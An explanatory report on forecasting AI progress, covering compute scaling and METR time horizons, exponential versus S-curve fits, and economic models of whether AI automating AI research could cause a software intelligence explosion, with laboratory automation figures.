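A better test compares models that share a recipe but differ in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives an early example. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and its pass rate on a subset of short programming problems, using models trained with at least a thousand times less compute. The average across problems followed an approximate power law, although performance on a single problem could get worse with scale. OpenAI also described a test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have missed this reversal.

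Whitfill and colleagues made a similar comparison for time horizons. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods stayed nearly the same while compute varied over about four orders of magnitude. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured only the Llama models directly on METR's tasks. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope shared by all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test.

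The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because the three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller ones had far more text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the compute an optimally trained model would have needed to reach the same loss. With this adjustment, the shared slope explained 95%. This is the most direct evidence that extra compute lengthens horizons when methods stay fixed, but it comes from only two model families, both well below the current frontier, and the researchers do not call it decisive.

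Redwood Research guesses that ten times more effective compute could give three times as many copies of a model, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better, measured against the variation among people in a profession. Part of the evidence for the last figure is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5, beat it by between 0.5 standard deviations (on the SAT, a university entrance test) and 1.4 (on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for postgraduate courses). Three successive OpenAI reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation each in mathematics and programming contests.

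Steady gains in standard deviations look faster than exponential when converted to rank. In a profession of 2 million people, moving from one to two standard deviations above the median takes someone from about 300,000th place to 50,000th, a sixfold improvement. Moving from three to four takes them from 2,700th to 63rd, an improvement of more than fortyfold. Redwood Research calls the whole exercise speculative, and other comparisons it considered, such as brain size and a Go-playing program, gave figures of 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

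### What slower compute would do

To forecast a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues combine the straight line with their model of research, in which software progress depends on compute for experiments. If horizon and compute both grew at constant rates in the past, their logarithmic growth rates stay in proportion:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

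The table applies this rule to two past trends, doubling every seven months and doubling every four months, both with fivefold annual growth in compute. The last row assumes that spending stops rising and only the price-performance of chips improves.

| Future growth in compute per year | Doubling time if it was 7 months | Doubling time if it was 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 4 months |
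| 3-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 2.24-fold | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1.49-fold | 28 months | 16 months |

A working month is about 167 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon is 3.4 doublings away from a one-month horizon. Those doublings would take about 14 months at the fastest rate in the table and almost eight years at the slowest.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that horizon is shorter today, so more of the growth needed to reach one month would happen after compute growth slows.

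The ratio between growth in training compute and growth in the time horizon has already changed once. The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months towards four, but training compute did not begin to grow faster. Either reasoning training changed how much each unit of compute extends the horizon, or something outside the model sped up progress. The rule is still useful for estimating how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress if methods keep improving as they have, but forecasts that assume a constant ratio for a decade deserve much less confidence.

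### Exponential or S-curve

METR rejected a curve that levels off because it found no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data imply very different ceilings. In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the Wharton business school fitted a single S-curve to METR's data. The curve failed eleven days later, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon is more than three times GPT-5's.

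The curve from Ge and colleagues seemed to fit better than it did because they minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives 2 minutes for a model whose horizon is 1 minute, and 140 minutes for one whose horizon is 150. Once squared, the 10-minute error counts 100 times as much as the 1-minute error, although it is only 7% of the true horizon. The latest few models therefore determine the shape of the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which counts proportional errors equally at every length. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair for this reason and that they had held back no data to test either curve.

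The forecast from their second fit, which uses separate curves for basic ability and reasoning, stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Unfortunately, the two forecasts diverge just after leading models reached the limit of METR's older tasks. The November update favours continued exponential growth on checkable work, but a few months of results cannot rule out a plateau that has only just begun.

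The arithmetic of S-curves explains why the data say so little. If a horizon h approaches a ceiling K along a logistic curve, its growth rate is

r × (1 − h / K)

where r is the rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than an exponential, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% slower. If the horizon doubled every four months at first, it would go from 10% to 50% of the ceiling in about 13 months, a fivefold increase. Someone who extended the trend from the 10% mark would have predicted a sevenfold increase. That gap is a factor of 1.4, smaller than the usual error in a single METR estimate. Horizon data can therefore reject a ceiling that models have already broken through, and they can show that progress has been fast for several years. They cannot reveal a ceiling a few multiples above the best current model.

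Scott Alexander argues more generally, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, that people tend to predict the end of exponential trends too early. He accepts that every exponential must end, and gives airspeed records as an example of one that did. But United Nations demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to stop, just as the Wharton researchers did with AI.

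Alexander recommends Lindy's law to someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. Under this law, a process typically lasts about as long again as it has lasted already. Under his assumptions, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + x) chance of lasting at least x more. If AI's trend began in 2019, he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it will end within two.

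That number depends on where the trend starts. Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and both the ECI and METR's horizons suggest a change in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If we count from September 2024, the rule gives a nearly even chance of another change in the two years after November 2026, and that change could be an acceleration. Lindy's law is a fair reply to someone who predicts a plateau without evidence, but forecasters know enough about budgets, chips and data to make better predictions than the rule does. Alexander also prefers explicit models where they exist, and he asks those who predict a plateau to say what will cause it.

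### Whether scaling has stopped working

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), run from Stanford University, publishes an expert assessment every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the third, from November 2026. The assessment's 12-person panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but warns that developers are running short of new high-quality data and that the computation behind frontier models has become too expensive. The panel thinks future gains will come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also finds no sign of AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

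Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose work on AlexNet helped start the growth in compute, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that scaling language models alone will never produce human-level AI. He wants systems that predict events in an abstract model of the world instead of predicting each word.

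Both raise the problem of how much experience machines need. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a teenager who needs 50 supervised hours to learn to drive with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager's practice comes to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. The comparison leaves out what the teenager had already learned from years of seeing and moving, but that learning would have to replace a great deal of driving to close the gap. Language models also stop learning when training ends, whereas people keep learning on the job. If these are faults of the design, a larger model of the same kind would have them too.

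Sceptics can also point to the measurements. Since 2024, most of the improvement in the ECI has come with reasoning training, and models without it have improved less than half as fast. Much of the progress in 2025 did not need larger training runs. The gains are largest where a program can check the answer. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

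The results of 2026 contradict the claim that progress has stalled. The ECI was still rising by 14 points a year in November, and horizons passed 16 hours. The results conflict less with the AI100 panel's view, because the panel expects longer reasoning and better algorithms to drive progress. But a model that reasons for longer uses more compute, so part of the progress the panel predicts would still come from scaling compute. Larger pretraining runs also still help, according to Bengio and colleagues, and OpenAI returned to them with GPT-6 Astra.

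LeCun's claim about human-level AI is harder to test with either scale. A longer horizon on software tasks shows that a trained model can do more, but does not measure how much experience it needed to learn those tasks. A better test would be whether models can learn unfamiliar work from a few examples, and whether their judgement on open-ended tasks improves as fast as their coding.

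## AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems did AI research, AI progress could accelerate instead of compounding at a steady rate, because better models would produce more research, which would lead to still better models.

Many people call AI that speeds up AI research "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what the term covers. According to METR (2026), some use it for any feedback from AI into its own development, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for development without humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines whether AI would keep accelerating its own progress while staff and compute stay fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean faster and faster progress from software alone. The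 mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion, but it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### The growth equation

Whitfill and colleagues' model of software progress is one version of an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies. With all research effort R as the input, instead of only compute for experiments, it becomes

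rate of change of A = θ × R^λ × A^(1−b)

A is software efficiency, θ is a constant and b is again how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^b

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. Growth has stayed fairly steady so far because laboratories keep hiring people and buying chips.

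Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − b)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than b and slows if λ is smaller than b. The ratio λ/b, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

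Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A single AI takes two months to write the two papers that double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, twice as many as before, the two AIs also need two months and the pace stays the same, which corresponds to r = 1. Progress slows if the doubling takes six papers, which need three months, and speeds up if it takes three, which need a month and a half.

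If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for three values of r when the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Doubling of software | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 54 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 73 days | 30 days | 7.5 days |
| Fifth | 98 days | 30 days | 4.7 days |
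| Total for a 32-fold gain | 296 days | 150 days | 73 days |

With r at 3, the equation gives infinite efficiency on day 81. In reality, r would fall towards zero as software approached whatever physical limit exists for a fixed set of chips. With r at 0.7, the equation has progress slowing from the start, but efficiency still grows 32-fold in ten months, faster than the 15-fold annual growth in effective compute that today's trends imply.

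A value of r only slightly above 1 would be hard to recognise. If r is 1.07, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, a doubling time that started at 30 days would have fallen only to 19.

The 30-day starting point is a guess. Forethought assumes that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and that full automation would cut this to a month or two. The chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and this could rise to millions within a few years. But the first AI systems to match human researchers may need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

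### Estimating r

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, the equation gives

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

where both are logarithmic rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares published estimates with a new one. They include Epoch AI's figures for three fields and a second Forethought report from 2025.

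| Estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Epoch AI, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought's second report, based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's first report started from similar evidence. It raised r by up to a factor of two for post-training and other gains that multiply with better training algorithms, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities, which gave a range of 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing. Both the increase and the reduction are judgements, and each is large enough to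 determine whether the estimate of r is above 1.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's figure for language models counts published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers), which came from work on images. Counting the staff and chips of one laboratory leaves out academic research. Inputs outside the laboratories have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

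Counting compute as a research input lowers the estimate of r. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. If compute has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, total inputs grew 3.2-fold a year. If software also improved threefold a year, r is about 0.95.

The equation may also be unreliable at these speeds. Jones developed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, which implies that enough AI researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

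### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI multiplies the supply of researchers but not the supply of chips, the result depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard production function with equal weights on compute K and research labour L is

R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

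The two inputs are good substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits the total. The table starts with one unit of each and increases only research labour.

| Research labour multiplied by | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2,550 |

At the higher elasticity, research effort keeps rising as AI researchers are added, but at the lower one it can never more than double. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if σ is 0.83, still on the side of complements, unlimited researchers would raise research effort about 30-fold. So complementarity does not rule out a large burst of progress before the shortage of compute stops it.

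Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, progress explodes whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must exceed 1, so with a weight of one third, r must exceed 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

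They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how far a laboratory shifted towards compute when compute became cheaper relative to wages. σ is above 1 if the ratio of compute to staff rises by more than 1% for each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, depended on how they measured compute. With raw compute, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means the inputs were strong substitutes. When they instead divided research compute by training compute, to count experiments close in size to the largest model a laboratory trains, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra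 researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two specifications disagree because an operation on a chip became much cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. As computing prices fell relative to wages, laboratories bought so much more compute that its share of spending rose, as happens when compute is a good substitute for staff. But frontier models grew faster than prices fell, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests they could not replace those experiments with staff.

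The data provide little basis for choosing between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, which makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. The second regression also uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute, so its result near zero is weak evidence. The one-third ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

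A low elasticity of substitution (σ) between raw compute and labour is hard to reconcile with history. The compute available for experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while the labour devoted to leading AI research has grown by perhaps three or four. If σ were 0.5, compute would have stopped being the scarce input long ago, yet laboratories still complain of shortages. The experiments specification avoids this problem because the compute needed for a useful experiment grew along with the models.

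A common reply to the objection that limited compute will slow AI research, made by Forethought, is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This is true for a model of fixed capability. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest model, better algorithms do not change how many the chips can run. Getting more research from the same chips would then require AI systems that learn more from small experiments. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance from much smaller runs shows that this is possible for some questions. These systems could also catch mistakes before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and concentrate on prompting and tools, which need less compute.

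Training time is another possible limit, since each generation of models currently takes months to train. Forethought replies that developers could divide efficiency gains between better models and shorter runs. With a 30-fold gain, they could make a run three times shorter and use the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. Having to shorten runs would delay an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

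The elasticity may also change over time. Whitfill suggests that progress could accelerate while σ is above 1, then slow down once σ falls below 1. Estimates from laboratories run by people may therefore be a poor guide to later stages, when the ratio of thinking to experiments would be far outside the recorded range.

### Algorithms that need scale, and data

Estimates of r may be too high because some past software gains, such as those from the transformer, grew with training compute. Counting that growth as software progress raises the numerator of r, but the growth would not occur in a software explosion, where compute stays fixed.

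In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this argument but expects the correction to be small. He guesses that AI companies compare new methods with fairly recent ones, so compute has little time to grow between measurements. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain including the effect of scale is 3.3-fold. To remove that effect, the company should also train a model with the new methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

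The correction matters more than it appears to, because r depends on the logarithm of the gain. Reducing the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, which would take an estimate of 1.2 down to 0.9. Davidson chose these numbers only to illustrate the method, so we can't tell from them whether the effect is small or decisive. His defence applies to measurements that companies make internally every few months. But several published estimates of software progress cover about a decade, during which training compute grew enormously, so they need a larger correction.

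Data could limit the loop in a similar way. If most software progress comes from better training data, AI researchers would have to keep producing it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI systems could help build data and practice environments for post-training. Since post-training works best on problems whose answers can be checked, the loop might improve coding and mathematics quickly but judgement more slowly.

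### More AI researchers or better ones

The growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His alternative divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. He treats the tasks as complements, meaning that extra work on one cannot fully make up for a lack of work on another.

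In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with almost no computation, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computation has to cover more and more tasks. Each measure therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

Tadepalli pools four estimates into an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Counting only people as research input, staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so r is 1.07. The same efficiency gain would give an r of about 0.8 with the broader OpenAI measure, which includes compute.

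To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. If AI can do every research task up to a certain length, a longer horizon means a larger automated share. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did half of all research, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and another to 8%. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from extra training compute, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

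In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of cases. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs.

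The capability estimate deserves less confidence than its size suggests. It assumes that a laboratory's research has the same mix of short and long tasks as the 96 tasks METR selected for testing models, which may not be true. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which the main objection to an explosion is about. It assumes that people will always have some tasks to do, and it counts superhuman research judgement only as extra efficiency.

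### What laboratories report

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its AI research is automated. It divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and did not publish the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the total.

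A share of tasks is also different from a gain in speed. If the 26% took staff no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people spend time supervising it.

The change was rapid, but slower than Tadepalli's capability estimate implies. With Tadepalli's horizon doubling time of 131 days, the share of work left to people should fall by almost three quarters in six months. In Anthropic's figures, the share that Claude does not lead fell by about a quarter. The two measures are not equivalent, since a laboratory may keep people in charge of work that a model could do, but the difference is a reason to treat the 3.45 figure with caution.

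Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is doing a growing share of the company's development work, but that no system can yet build its own successor unaided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites several figures from the company. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive.

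The fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and in an earlier METR experiment AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, particularly when AI makes code easy to write.

OpenAI's figures mainly describe how much it uses coding agents. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of agent spending by the median researcher, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. At $600 a day, a researcher would use $150,000 worth of compute in 250 working days. Willison suspects that the late jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently considers the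 agents valuable, but spending is an input to research and doesn't directly measure how much faster models improve.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to turn such reports into a rough test. It sets r at 1 by assuming that algorithms and research inputs both grow threefold a year. At that value, progress speeds up only if each doubling of software efficiency at least doubles research effort. A doubling also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

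Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. At the threshold of 15% per point, it would have risen roughly 12-fold. The 1.4- to 2-fold gains from METR's survey imply only 2% to 4% per point. The gain in total research effort is smaller still, since engineers' time is only one of the inputs to research.

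The writer and futurist Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the 16-point comparison, a loop that weak would mean research is now about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive as it was in early 2025, close to the lower survey results. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies and acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

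The result depends heavily on how fast software is assumed to improve. Epoch AI's best guess for all software gains is tenfold a year. At that rate, with research inputs still growing threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, so a true fourfold gain would be enough. The calculation also averages over a period in which AI agents went from novelty to daily use, so the latest models may add more per point than the average. In their note for METR, two of the economists who made the calibration call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

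An acceleration could also be real but narrow or brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other process. Some gains also soon reach a limit, since code cannot run faster than a chip's peak speed. AI could therefore produce a burst of algorithmic progress without comparable progress on the broad skills that matter to the economy.

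Forecasters consider a sharp near-term acceleration possible but unlikely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because full automation speeds up progress indefinitely only if the returns to research effort (r) are high enough.

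The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. The Epoch Capabilities Index has shown no acceleration as laboratories handed more research to AI, while Anthropic's internal test scores have risen faster since late 2025. Naam argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. If so, AI could be contributing a lot even if the trend stays steady. A slowdown in the growth of staff and compute would provide better evidence. If software kept improving at its old rate during the slowdown, AI would probably be replacing the progress that used to come from adding staff and compute.
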